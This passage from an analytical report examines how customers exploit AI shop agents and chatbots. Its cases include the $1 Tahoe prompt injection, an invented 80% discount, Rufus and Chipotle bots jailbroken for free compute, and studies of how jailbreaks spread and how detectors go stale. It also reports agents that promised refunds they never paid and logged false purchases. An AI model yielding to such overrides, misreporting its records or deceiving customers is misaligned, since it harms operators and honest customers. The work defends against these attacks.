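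Anthropic and Andon Labs offered another explanation, saying that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. A model can more easily lose track of its goals as instructions, conversations and records pile up. Seventy journalists write more than five do, so this explanation also predicts a collapse after the channel opened, even if they all asked honest questions. It could also explain why the second version was firm at first, since it had presumably started with a shorter history.

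Graham also told the newspaper that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. That may be why the agent was so easy to manipulate, but it can't explain the change during the first week, because the agent ran on the same model before and after the channel opened.

The strongest evidence that the customers mattered comes from comparing the two offices. While the journalists were emptying their machine, Anthropic's own shops were making a profit every week. Anthropic says that the journalists tested the set-ups of both phases, so their second version had much the same design as the agent in Anthropic's shops. Anthropic's employees had spent months trying to break the agent and were getting bored, while the journalists had just started. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Anthropic's shops also sold profitable branded merchandise, and the people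 overseeing them had stepped in when an employee confused the agent about who was in charge.

In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says the biggest reason the agent did worse in the real shop was that people could talk to it. In the company's simulated vending business, other AI programs play the customers. His explanation could refer to people exploiting the agent, but also to the wide variety of their requests.

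None of the trials varied only the number of exploiters. Andon Labs could test this by running copies of the same agent in several offices with equal numbers of customers and messages, and asking a different share of customers in each office to seek undeserved concessions. If the agents with more exploiters granted them sooner, a full context window could not be the reason. The seven machines of 2025 were fairly close to this setup, but the agents used different models, and Andon Labs did not publish results for each site.

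### Shops and trials in 2026

Later agents seem to have been harder to exploit, although the evidence is thin. Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells things like candles and clothes and is run by an agent called Luna. Customers pick up a phone to talk to Luna. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), a visitor who tried to mislead the agent could not get a discount on a $75 hoodie or find out the shop's profit margins.

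That example covers one customer on one visit. Using a phone may also help limit the spread of exploits, because a customer who talks to the agent alone doesn't see what others have obtained, whereas people in a shared Slack channel do. If so, the shop would be safer than the newsroom even if its agent were equally gullible.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test more like the newsroom trial. Before a conference, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune magazine used Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that had to buy supplies for the guests, and immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to order firearms or marijuana. It also rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery in which one editor presented a request as officially approved, whereas the newsroom's agent had eventually accepted forged minutes.

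Vendo did lose track of several orders and record items as bought when they weren't, because dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. The night before the conference, it ordered everything at once. The workload disrupted its record-keeping but not its refusals, which is some evidence that a crowd of users isn't enough to make an agent generous. However, firearms are easier to refuse than discounts, and one forged letter is a much weaker attack than 140 messages followed by a set of corporate documents. Lichtenberg does not name the model, so the improvement could have come from the model or from the way Andon Labs set it up.

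Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that after six months the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he now doubts people could do much better. He runs the company that builds these agents, and the article gives no sales or refund figures to support his claims. The longest period with published results in which the agents held firm is still the run of profitable weeks at Anthropic's shops from October to December 2025, when customers had already lost interest in cheating.

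An agent can also protect its profits at the expense of honest customers. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* mentions that an agent in Andon Labs' vending simulation promised customers refunds and never paid them. Judged only by weekly profits, such an agent would look like one that had learned to resist exploiters.

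## Case reports: discounts and free service obtained from public chatbots

In the office trials, companies invited employees and journalists to test the agents, but anyone can try to exploit a chatbot on a public website, and a screenshot of a successful attempt can spread online within hours. Press reports show that a trick worked at least once and, if the dates are precise enough, how soon other people copied it and how soon the firm reacted. They can't show how common exploitation is, because reporters don't cover routine customer conversations.

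### The $1 car

In December 2023, the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, had a chatbot that the software company Fullpath had built on OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), a software engineer named Chris White was looking at cars on the site on a Saturday when he noticed the ChatGPT label. He asked the bot to write a computer program, and it did. He posted screenshots on the social network Mastodon, and hours later someone else copied them to X, where they went viral. On Sunday, Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, received an automatic alert about unusually high traffic on the dealer's site, and his team quickly shut down the bot there, about a day after White's request.

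By then, other visitors had moved on from requesting free programming to bargaining over car prices. Chris Bakke, a developer, gave the bot a new instruction about how to answer customers, and it accepted his offer of $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe, which starts at $58,195 according to VentureBeat. Other users told similar stories on X and Reddit, and one claimed to have convinced the bot that it worked for Tesla. The dealer did not honour Bakke's deal, so nobody got anything of value except some free answers. According to Upworthy, the site's live chat later returned, apparently without the ability to negotiate.

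Fullpath published a count of attempts to exploit its chatbot, which firms in this position rarely do. *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023) reports 3,000 attempts to make the bot say silly things, of which 99% failed, leaving about 30 successes. It also reports hundreds of attempts to hack the bot, all of which failed. But in a statement included in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, Fullpath said it had thwarted all of more than 3,000 hacking attempts. Horwitz's version is easier to believe because it is consistent with the screenshots of successful attempts. Business Insider also read some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused.

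A 1% success rate is far below the 6.5% to 26.5% that Zhang measured with scripted customers. However, many of the 3,000 attempts may have come after Fullpath had tightened the bot. When a writer at The Autopian tried the trick on the Sunday, the bot replied only that it could not help with anything except cars. The number of people involved is also unclear, since Horwitz said that some kept trying for hours.

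Horwitz estimated that several hundred dealers used Fullpath's chatbots. This helped the trick spread, and VentureBeat reported similar incidents at other dealers with the same bot. It also helped Fullpath stop the trick, because one company could change all the bots. About a day after the first posts, The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* found that the bots at two other dealers refused every question unrelated to cars. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes another failed attempt to copy the trick. Fullpath also added a feature that automatically bans pranksters, and the copycats' attempts gave the company a log of thousands of things that people try.

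One screenshot had reached thousands of people at once, and most of those who copied White seem to have wanted a funny reply to post, not a car. Their reward was attention, which a dealer can't reduce by capping discounts.

### The 80% discount

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* retells a Reddit post of 6 February 2026 by the owner of a small British business. A customer who did want the goods had spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to invent a discount and then to keep raising it. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* adds that the bot first offered 25% and ended at 80%. It then produced a discount code.

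The shop's ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. When the owner tried to cancel, the customer gave him three days to honour the order or face a small claims case. Hinojosa reports that the owner refunded the deposit and cancelled anyway.

If £8,000 was the price before the discount, the discount was worth £6,400. A shop that gains £2 from each honest customer, like the lamp shop, would need 3,200 of them to cover that amount. The owner lost little because software outside the conversation didn't recognise the code, and because he saw the order before he shipped anything.

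The evidence is a single anonymous post, and there are no known copycat attempts. The owner did not name his shop, so readers could hardly have tried the same bot. They could have tried the same persistence on other shops' bots, but nobody could trace those attempts back to the post.

The customer apparently told no lies, but he counts as an exploiter because the bot had no authority to give discounts. Many onlookers took his side. One wrote on X that he was "fully on the customer's side" and that a business owner who replaced people with AI deserved the punishment. In experiments by Karpus and colleagues, Americans felt little guilt about exploiting a machine. If bystanders also approve, embarrassment won't hold people back either. However, the people who comment on such a post are not a random sample of shoppers.

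### Free use of Amazon's assistant

Some users try to get free use of the language model behind a chatbot. Rufus, a shopping assistant in Amazon's app, had more than 300 million users in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*. Fast Company reports that people on Reddit worked out in late 2025 that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude, which costs $20 a month by subscription. Amazon itself names Claude Sonnet among the models behind Rufus. The Reddit users claimed that Amazon relied on a simple keyword filter and that they could persuade the assistant to bypass it. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* describes a tip for using Claude free of charge through Amazon.

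Forum users may exaggerate, but security researchers also got Rufus to answer questions far outside shopping, so the weakness was real. The number of people who exploited it and the cost to Amazon are unknown.

A customer who gets a false refund of £50 gains as much as the shop loses. When someone gets free use of a model, the gain and the loss can differ widely, because the user saves the price of a subscription and the firm pays only for the computing. If each free rider used $5 worth of computing a month, 100,000 of them would cost Amazon $6 million a year. But they would be only one in 3,000 of Rufus's users, and the others would cover the cost if each brought in two cents a year. People copy a technique because of what they gain from it, so this one could spread quickly without doing the firm much harm.

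Fast Company dates the successful attempts from late 2025 to early 2026. Amazon therefore seems to have taken much longer than Fullpath to update its chatbot, although users may have gone through several techniques in that time. Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa in 2026, but The Daily Upside attributes this to Amazon wanting one assistant across its products, not to abuse.

### Hoaxes and disputed cases

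In spring 2026, posts on LinkedIn, Instagram and X claimed that McDonald's customer-service bot would debug computer programs for free. Fast Company noticed that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and that the screenshots were probably fake. The unnamed source may have wanted to protect the company, but the reuse of one image supports the denial. If the trick had worked, people would have posted many different conversations, as they did in the Chevrolet case.

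A case involving the restaurant chain Chipotle is disputed. In March 2026, a LinkedIn post appeared to show the chain's bot, Pepper, answering programming questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated the post as genuine and reported that Chipotle had already fixed the problem. A Chipotle spokeswoman said that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code.

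Then, in June, the developer Rob Dezendorf released a program that connected Pepper to a coding tool. According to the project's page, which Downes (2026) quotes in *ChipotlAI-Max*, the bot was still answering such questions. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product to stop this.

Somebody may have faked the March image even though the bot could write code. But the events of June make it hard to believe the spokeswoman's broader claim that Pepper couldn't write code. A program that anyone can run is better evidence than a screenshot, and a company usually closes a gap only if there was one. Some doubt remains about Gizmodo's account because it relies heavily on Dezendorf, who started the project as a joke and hoped Chipotle might hire him for a marketing campaign.

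Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the viral posts gave him the idea. He then encouraged other developers to do the same with other large retailers' bots, and published instructions. So even a faked screenshot could lead people to a real weakness, at the same company or another.

The table compares the attention that four of these cases received with what is known about their use.

| Case | Public attention | Known use |
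|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet | Thousands of likes and reposts for White's first post | About 3,000 attempts, about 30 of them successful |
| UK discount | Press coverage as far away as India | One customer |
| McDonald's | 1.6 million views and 30,000 likes | None confirmed |
| Chipotle coding tool | 824 "stars" (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub | Dozens of copies of the code, number of users unknown |

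Viral posts make the McDonald's trick look far more widespread than the others, although perhaps nobody ever used it. The figures for that case came from a trending summary by Grok, X's AI model, which presented the users' tests of the bot as fact. Someone collecting cases from such summaries could count one hoax several times.

Hoaxes also distort comparisons between how techniques spread and when firms update their chatbots. People have less reason to share a real technique once the firm has fixed the weakness it exploits. Posts about a fake technique can keep circulating because there is no weakness to fix, and this can make it seem that techniques survive every update.

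Case reports can also undercount real exploits. Exploiters who profit from a technique have reason to keep it quiet, so viral cases are skewed toward funny tricks over profitable ones. Companies also have a reason to claim that a real exploit was faked. Server logs would avoid most of these problems, but Fullpath is the only one of these firms that published figures from its logs, and its two accounts are inconsistent.

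### A bot that was built to haggle

The chatbot Nibble, made by a British start-up of the same name, is designed to offer discounts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate*, describes how George McGowan, a software engineer in London, tried to get it to ignore its instructions and sell him a £940 mattress for £500. It refused and made a counteroffer, and he eventually paid £870.

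His post about it on X brought a spike of users, Nibble co-founder Jamie Ettedgui said in 404 Media's *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount*. Several said they had tried to trick the bot too, but Ettedgui told Fortune that none had succeeded. They ended up comparing who had got the best price.

One of these users, who haggled hard but could get no lower than £862, assumed that the shop sets fixed price limits in separate software and that the language model only handles the conversation. The company did not confirm this. The price was only £8 less than McGowan paid, which is consistent with a fixed minimum at or just below £862. A cautious model could produce the same result without a fixed minimum, and two prices are not much evidence.

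If there is such a minimum, the shop had little to fear from the rush of users. McGowan expected people to share guides on getting the best price, and wondered how the seller would cope. If the shop earns £300 on a mattress at full price, it would earn £222 at £862. Even if every buyer had read a guide and got that lowest price, the policy would amount to a permanent 8% sale, and the shop would earn as much in total as before if the bot raised sales by about 35%.

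The dealer and the British shop also had limits outside the conversation, since their bots could not complete a sale. But these limits applied only after the bot had made a promise, so the British owner still had to deal with an angry customer. A limit on refunds protects a shop less than a minimum price does, because a customer can come back with another false claim, while the shop earns something on every sale at its minimum.

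### Published guides to getting a discount

Guides of the kind McGowan expected already exist for ordinary customer-service chats. ConsumerAffairs' *Ask, don't hunt* gives seven ready-made discount requests and lists retailers where they have tended to work. In Tom's Guide's *I used AI to trigger subscription discounts*, a journalist describes having AI models write polite messages saying she was considering cancelling a subscription. Many companies' automated systems respond to such messages with an offer, and she got a lower phone bill and a free phone for her husband.

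These are legitimate ways to bargain as long as the customer tells the truth. A customer who is really thinking of cancelling gives the company useful information by saying so. One who copies the same words from a guide with no intention of cancelling is bluffing, but the company receives the same message from both.

Advice on honest bargaining and reports of exploits also spread through the same channels. Nibble's customers compared prices on X, where the $1 Chevrolet Tahoe had become famous, and the consumer-finance site Market Realist retold the Tahoe story. A researcher who counted posts about getting discounts from chatbots would therefore count both kinds, and an operator who reacted to all of them would penalise customers who had only asked for a discount.

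Such discounts seem easier to get from human agents than from AI agents. A ConsumerAffairs article advises readers to ask for a human, because AI assistants often don't understand the request. The writer got $10 off at a shoe retailer by asking for an exception to a new-members-only offer, the kind of concession a generous strategy allows.

NDTV's *AI Chatbot Pretends To Be Human* reports that an American Express customer who suspected the support agent "David" was not a person got it to write a haiku. A commenter recalled similarly getting a Sony support bot to solve math problems. White had made a similar off-topic request in 2023. These customers made their requests as a test, not to get something for free, but anyone who knows the test can also use it to look for a free language model.

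### When a firm must keep its bot's promise

The cost of a successful exploit depends partly on whether the firm has to honour the concession. The best-known ruling on this question did not involve an exploit. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy and refused to pay. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate.

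Hinojosa argues that courts should also apply the doctrine of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a firm is bound by its agent's promise if the firm's own conduct led a reasonable customer to believe the agent had the power to make it. To the objection that firms might delay useful technology for fear of liability, Hinojosa replies that the firm chooses the chatbot and can supervise it, whereas a customer has no way to check its answers.

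On either basis, the customer must have had good reason to believe the bot. Someone who has just told a bot to agree with everything can't reasonably believe that it has sold him a car for $1, and Business Insider notes that the deal was not binding. The British customer also had a weak case, because he had spent an hour pushing the discount up, though no court ruled on it. But a customer who asks once and gets 15% off has no reason to be suspicious, because shops routinely grant such discounts in live chats. The law therefore protects firms less well against modest concessions, which many customers might obtain, than against the absurd ones that go viral.

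*AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, June 2026) reports that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the price was too high. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), which appears to cover the same case, reports that the customer thought he had out-bargained a human salesman. A customer who doesn't know he is dealing with a machine has a stronger claim to have relied on its offer, and he is bargaining rather than exploiting a known weakness.

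The law does little to deter people who use a bot for free computing. The lawyers Gizmodo consulted thought the Chipotle project was unlikely to count as criminal hacking, because the bot was open to everyone. One of them compared it to taking too many free cheese samples. Chipotle could perhaps sue for breach of its terms of use, but it would struggle to prove damages because its costs had hardly changed. Dezendorf took a greater legal risk by publicly inviting others to copy him, since the invitation showed intent and increased the number of companies that could sue. If such a case succeeded, it would discourage people from publishing techniques more than from using them.

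In both the Chevrolet and the British case, the firm could refuse because it still had the goods. A shop whose agent pays refunds immediately loses this advantage. If a false claim succeeds, the customer already has the money, and the shop must find out that the claim was false, prove it, and decide whether £50 is worth pursuing.

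## Measurements: how fast exploit techniques spread and defences are updated

Screenshots can show that a trick has reached other people, but not what share of customers use it or how quickly that share grows. Whether an operator can keep up depends on how long it takes to update its defences and how long the odds that a customer uses the trick take to double. The closest measurements of doubling time come from fraud against a government loan programme, and those of update time come from filters that protect general-purpose chatbots.

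### Loan fraud among Facebook friends

In April 2020 the US government started the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent $793 billion to small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic through banks and online lenders. The loans were forgivable, so a borrower might never have to repay. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024) examined 11.5 million of them in *Is Fraud Contagious?*. They flagged a loan as suspicious if, for example, the company had no valid registration, several loans went to one home address, or the borrower had reported far more jobs to another relief programme. On average, they flagged 12.4% of loans, with the share ranging from almost zero in some counties to over 30% in others.

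If each applicant had decided alone whether to cheat, the shares should have been more even. Griffin and colleagues therefore calculated how strongly each zip code (a US postal area) was tied to places with a lot of fraud:

social proximity to fraud of area i = Σ sᵢⱼfⱼ / Σ sᵢⱼ

Here fⱼ is the number of suspicious loans per resident in another area j, and sᵢⱼ is the number of Facebook friendships between areas i and j, divided by the product of their numbers of users. Suppose area i has ties to two places, and its ties to the one with 0.06 suspicious loans per resident are three times as strong as its ties to the one with 0.02. Its social proximity is (3 × 0.06 + 0.02)/4 = 0.05. If the ties to the second place were three times as strong instead, it would be 0.03.

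Among zip codes in the same county, those with one standard deviation higher social proximity to fraud had 1.07 standard deviations more suspicious loans per resident. Physical proximity to fraud also predicted more fraud when used alone, but not after controlling for social proximity.

Friends tend to resemble each other, so two areas linked by friendships could have similar fraud rates because both are poor, for example, and not because anyone passed on a technique. When Griffin and colleagues controlled for income, poverty, race, education and unemployment, the effect fell only from 1.11 to 1.07. The results were similar when they counted only friendships with places more than 500 miles away, which makes a shared local cause, such as an advertising campaign, unlikely. They also calculated that unmeasured similarities would need to matter three to six times as much as the measured ones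 to explain the whole effect, which is unlikely but possible.

Loan details suggest that people copied specific methods from one another. Sets of loans with the same lender, industry, amount and number of employees were more common in counties with strong social ties to each other. Griffin and colleagues also found 136 public social media groups about the relief programmes and matched over 17,600 members to loans by name. Members of groups whose posts seemed to promote fraud had substantially more suspicious loans than members of harmless groups. They also tended to use the online lender that their group discussed most.

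Some people didn't need to learn the method because an agent applied for them. In a related disaster loan programme, agents who worked in several zip codes tended to work in areas with strong ties to each other. Some agents had no suspicious loans, while others seemed to specialise in them, and an agent's past fraud rate predicted their later rate. The imitation models leave out such specialists. One specialist can spread a technique faster than people who have to learn it from each other, but an operator who catches that specialist can stop many false claims at once.

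### How fast the odds grew

Griffin and colleagues give the share of new loans that looked suspicious in particular months, which can be used to calculate how long the odds of a loan looking suspicious took to double. The table also includes a slower case they cite from Chetty, Friedman and Saez, in which Americans manipulated their reported income to get a larger tax credit. The last column was calculated for this report.

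| Practice | Share at start | Share at end | Odds doubled about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income manipulation for a tax credit, 1996 to 2009 | 1% | 3% | 8 years |
| Suspicious loans from traditional lenders, median county, April 2020 to May 2021 | 6.1% | 10.0% | 17 months |
| Suspicious loans from online lenders, median county, April 2020 to May 2021 | 6.9% | 28.7% | 5 months |
| Suspicious loans from online lenders, Chicago's county, April to July 2020 | 7.7% | 27.9% | 6 weeks |

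A 30-day lag would be too long for the lamp shop if the doubling time were 5.6 days. Even in Chicago, the odds took about seven times that long to double. The odds also grew much faster with online lenders than with traditional ones, although both kinds took part in the same programme in the same months. People who know a technique will look for a lender it works on. Similarly, users who trade tips about AI agents would probably concentrate on the most lenient shops.

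These doubling times are rough and could be too short or too long. Honest businesses may have applied early, in which case the suspicious share would have risen even without new fraudsters. Some honest loans must also have been flagged by mistake, which hides part of the growth in real fraud. If honest loans made up six percentage points of Chicago's suspicious share in both months, real fraud rose from 1.7% to 21.9%, and its odds doubled about every 23 days. Chicago was also an extreme case, and monthly figures cannot show a trick that spreads and dies out within a week.

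Typing a false refund claim into a chat window takes a minute, far less than a loan application, so a refund trick could spread faster than loan fraud did. But the loans were worth far more than £50, which gave people a stronger reason to copy the fraud. People also hear about the tax credit, the loans and the refund in different ways. Griffin and colleagues think online networks help to explain why loan fraud spread faster than earlier kinds of fraud.

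The government's response was slow even compared with Chicago's six weeks. According to *The Great Pandemic Swindle*, a report by the US watchdog group POGO, officials first flagged loans four months after lending began. By then, the suspicious share of online loans in Chicago had more than tripled. Lending continued until 31 May 2021, and the suspicious share in Chicago was close to 50% from February to May of that year.

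### Cheating in online games

People can also start cheating after being victims of it. Kim and Tsvetkova (2020), in *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization*, studied more than a million matches of a shooting game in which up to 100 players compete against strangers. They looked for players who started cheating after watching cheaters or being killed by them, and concluded that both experiences play a part.

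The imitation rule covers only the first kind, in which people copy someone who is doing better. A player who cheats because someone cheated her is passing on a loss. A shop's customers don't compete with each other, so exploiters don't harm honest customers directly. But if the shop reacts to false claims by asking everyone for photographs, an honest customer may feel punished for what others did, and be less reluctant to lie next time. If many customers reacted like that, the stricter policy would create some new exploiters. Nobody has tested this on refunds, and having to send a photograph is a much smaller loss than being knocked out of a game by a cheater.

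### Shared messages that get past chatbot safeguards

The longest dated record of techniques for exploiting chatbots covers jailbreak prompts, which people write to get a chatbot past its safeguards. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 of these prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Most appeared in Discord chat groups and Reddit forums until August 2023, but from September over three-quarters appeared on websites that collect prompts. The earliest of the five most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days.

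A website spreads exploit techniques faster because newcomers can find them without knowing anyone, and thousands of visitors can see the same technique in one day. Operators can also see what people share there, which they cannot do in a private chat group.

### How a filter goes out of date

Many companies use a separate detector to catch such messages before a language model answers them. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreak messages and 19,650 ordinary ones dated February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and tested it on the other nine.

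The share of jailbreaks that the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the nine months. To counter this, Piet and colleagues had the detector label each week's messages, then retrained it on all the data so far, including those labels. With the alarm threshold set so that only one ordinary message in 1,000 triggered a false alarm, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole test period, compared with 95.8% for the one that was never updated. Having people label every message gave the same result.

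In the last month, the detector without updates caught 94.5%, while the detectors retrained weekly and monthly both caught 99.7%. The mix of techniques seems to have changed slowly enough for monthly updates to keep up.

Retraining could also make things worse. A detector that started with one week of human labels instead of a month caught 98.0% without any updates, with one false alarm allowed per 100 ordinary messages. Retraining it on its own labels reduced that to 97.5% with weekly updates, 96.7% with monthly updates and 96.3% with updates every two months. When a detector starts with too little training data, retraining treats its mistakes as correct labels. With human labels, updating every two months was enough to catch 99.7%. For an operator, a supply of correct labels may therefore matter more than the interval between updates.

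The regularly retrained detector did badly against unfamiliar techniques. When Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automatically generated attack that were not in the collection, it caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. They therefore built a second method that looks at a message's effects instead of its wording. If a message has drawn a harmful answer, a program separates the part that may have defeated the safeguards from the request itself, and tries that part with ten other harmful requests. If it works for several different kinds of harm, it counts as a jailbreak. This method caught 51% and 79% of the successful unfamiliar attacks. It caught 95.9% of successful familiar jailbreaks, but Piet and colleagues judged it less accurate on these than the retrained detector.

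The finding that techniques change slowly depends partly on how Piet and colleagues built the collection. Only about 900 of the jailbreaks came directly from posts and conversations. They drew the other 3,000 from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Ten simulated users a day picked a prompt. On average, half of them chose mainly by total votes and half by how fast the votes were rising. Piet and colleagues therefore assumed that users learn from one another. Popular older prompts kept their votes, so simulated users continued to choose them, which makes techniques appear to change more slowly.

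Each prompt also entered the collection only on the day its votes peaked, so the data leave out the period when a technique is spreading but few people know it. That is when an operator most needs to act. The results show how well a detector detects techniques that are already popular, but not how much an exploiter could gain before a detector first receives a new one.

### What such a detector would do for a shop

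The lamp shop could use a detector to decide which claimants must send proof. Let t be the share of false claims that set off the alarm and a the share of honest claims that do so by mistake. A claim that sets off the alarm gets the strict policy, so the shop neither gains nor loses on it compared with being strict to everyone. Generosity towards the rest then pays as long as the odds of exploiters to honest claimants are below

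(1 − a)v / [(1 − t)L].

The table applies this to the shop's numbers (v = £2, L = £50) with one false alarm per 100 honest claims. It is an original illustration that assumes false refund claims are as easy to recognise as the jailbreaks Piet and colleagues tested. Their tests on unfamiliar attacks may have used a different alarm threshold.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Break-even share of exploiters |
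|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.8% |
| Existing detector from Meta, PromptGuard | 86.9% | 23% |
| Trained once, on one month of data | 98.0% | 66% |
| Retrained weekly | 99.8% | 95% |
| Retrained weekly, but facing an unfamiliar kind of attack | 10% | 4.2% |

A detector trained once and never updated would let the shop remain generous even if two-thirds of its claimants were exploiters. Updating the detector helps comparatively little, but an entirely new exploit technique removes nearly all of its benefit. The detector trained once is worth running when more than about one claimant in 2,500 is an exploiter, because it then saves the shop more on false claims than the shop loses by bothering honest customers.

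But the detector has to find something in the message that distinguishes exploiters. If it flags false and honest claims equally often, t equals a, and the break-even share is 3.8% again. This is likely when the only thing wrong with a message is that it isn't true.

### Quick fixes and slow ones

How quickly operators can update an agent's defences depends on what they change. Rewriting the agent's instructions or switching it off is fastest, and took the company behind the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot about a day. A separate detector can learn from new messages every week or month. Retraining the language model itself takes longest. Piet and colleagues write that it is expensive, and that the safety training of models in use is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. OpenAI's November 2023 version of ChatGPT reduced the success rate of 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues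 had collected to below 10%. By then the earliest prompts were about 11 months old.

Limits in the payment system are a separate category because they can work before anybody invents the technique. A program that caps refunds at £25, or rejects discount codes it didn't issue, does not need to recognise a trick, so its update lag is zero for any technique it covers. Such a program protected the British shop owner whose chatbot invented an 80% discount, and it worked on the first attempt.

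The loan programme offers some evidence that a rule of this kind can reduce fraud. Griffin and colleagues cite Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar, who found that requiring more documents for loans above $150,000 in 2021 reduced fraud without unduly burdening applicants. But the rule covered only large loans, and the suspicious share of all loans from online lenders was still rising that year. A refund cap has the same weakness, since exploiters can make several claims below it.

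| Fix | Time it takes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Changing instructions, or switching the agent off | About a day in the best-documented case | The same trick in different words, unless the agent is off |
| Retraining a separate detector | A week to a month | Unfamiliar techniques, and lies that read like honest claims |
| Limits in the payment system | None, if the limit already exists | Any claim within the limit |
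| Retraining the language model | Months or more | Techniques that people invent after the training |

### Whether copying outruns updating

We can test the fourth claim, that techniques spread faster than operators update their agents, against these times. The next table shows how long the lamp shop has before exploiters reach 3.8% of claimants. The first two rows use the growth of suspicious loans in Chicago. The last row assumes, as the theory does, that a public post makes the odds double every two days.

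| Odds double every | If 0.1% of claimants use the technique at the start | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 41 days (Chicago) | 220 days | 80 days |
| 23 days (Chicago, without the assumed honest loans) | 120 days | 45 days |
| 2 days (assumed for a viral post) | 11 days | 4 days |

If refund tricks spread as loan fraud did, changing the agent's instructions within a day or retraining a detector every month would be fast enough in all four cases. Retraining the language model, if it took six months, would be fast enough only in the slowest case. If a post about a trick went viral, a monthly detector update would come too late, but a change to the instructions would still be in time. Techniques would therefore spread faster than the language model could be retrained almost regardless of how people learned about them, but they could outpace the quicker fixes only if they reached many willing people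 at once.

The column that starts at 1% describes a shop whose exploiters already know each other, and the loan data suggest that such groups persist. Griffin and colleagues found that people in relief groups with high fraud rates were significantly more likely to be in groups about suspicious financial activity in 2022 and 2023, after the loan programme had ended. They were also more likely to be in groups about a later tax credit that the US tax authority regards as open to fraudulent claims. Since the groups outlasted the loan programme, fixing one shop's agent probably would not break up its group of exploiters.

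All of these comparisons assume that the operator starts work as soon as the technique appears, but the update lag also includes the time it takes to notice. Fullpath learned of its problem from an automatic alert about unusual traffic, whereas a rise in false claims from 0.1% to 1% of a shop's refunds would add only nine claims per thousand, which might go unnoticed. The first flags in the loan programme came after four months, so noticing can take longer than the whole time a shop has to respond.

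### Why safety filters may be a poor guide to refunds

The detector results probably carry over best to messages that try to talk an agent out of its instructions, including requests for discounts that it has no authority to give. Such a message often contains something that an honest customer would not write, and people who copy it from a website tend to keep the wording. The operator could also adapt the method of testing effects by having a program try the suspicious part of a customer's message on a copy of the agent, with other products and prices, to see whether the copy grants discounts that the rules forbid. The test does not depend on whether the customer told the truth.

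A false claim about a broken lamp has none of these features. It can be a single sentence that thousands of honest customers also send. Testing it on a copy of the agent would reveal nothing, because the agent is supposed to refund broken lamps. A wrongly paid refund also looks exactly like a correct one, whereas a harmful answer from a chatbot is visible in the conversation.

Correct labels would also be scarce. About one in six messages in Piet and colleagues' collection was a jailbreak. By contrast, a shop that received 1,000 claims a day, 0.1% of them from exploiters, would get about 30 false claims among 30,000 in a month, and would have to audit nearly all the claims to find those 30. If it relied on the detector's own labels instead, it would risk the decline that Piet and colleagues saw when they started with too little labelled data.

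People who exploit a shop may also adapt faster than the jailbreak writers in Piet and colleagues' study. The study assumes that those writers don't know about the detector or don't try to get round it. A customer who asks for a refund learns within seconds whether the claim worked, and can then try a different story or tell friends which one succeeded. Each refusal helps exploiters improve the technique, while the operator may wait weeks for an audit to show which paid claims were false.

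For lies of this kind, the update lag is mostly the time it takes to find out whether a claim is true, so the speed of retraining a model or filter hardly matters. The operator can shorten the lag by checking a random sample of refunds every week, or by occasionally asking for the lamp back. If the shop audits 2% of its 1,000 daily claims, it checks 140 a week. About five of those would be false at the break-even share of 3.8%, compared with one every seven weeks at a share of 0.1%. With a sample that small, the shop could detect that it is close to losing money, but not much earlier.

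## Business records: generous refund terms withdrawn after abuse

Shops gave refunds on trust long before they had AI agents, and some later withdrew those terms and explained why. No AI agent granted the refunds in the cases below, but the cases are still comparable because staff or software applied a generous rule to strangers, and customers could learn the rule and tell others. The cases also cover years, while an office trial covers a few weeks. They can't show whether people would treat a machine worse than a clerk.

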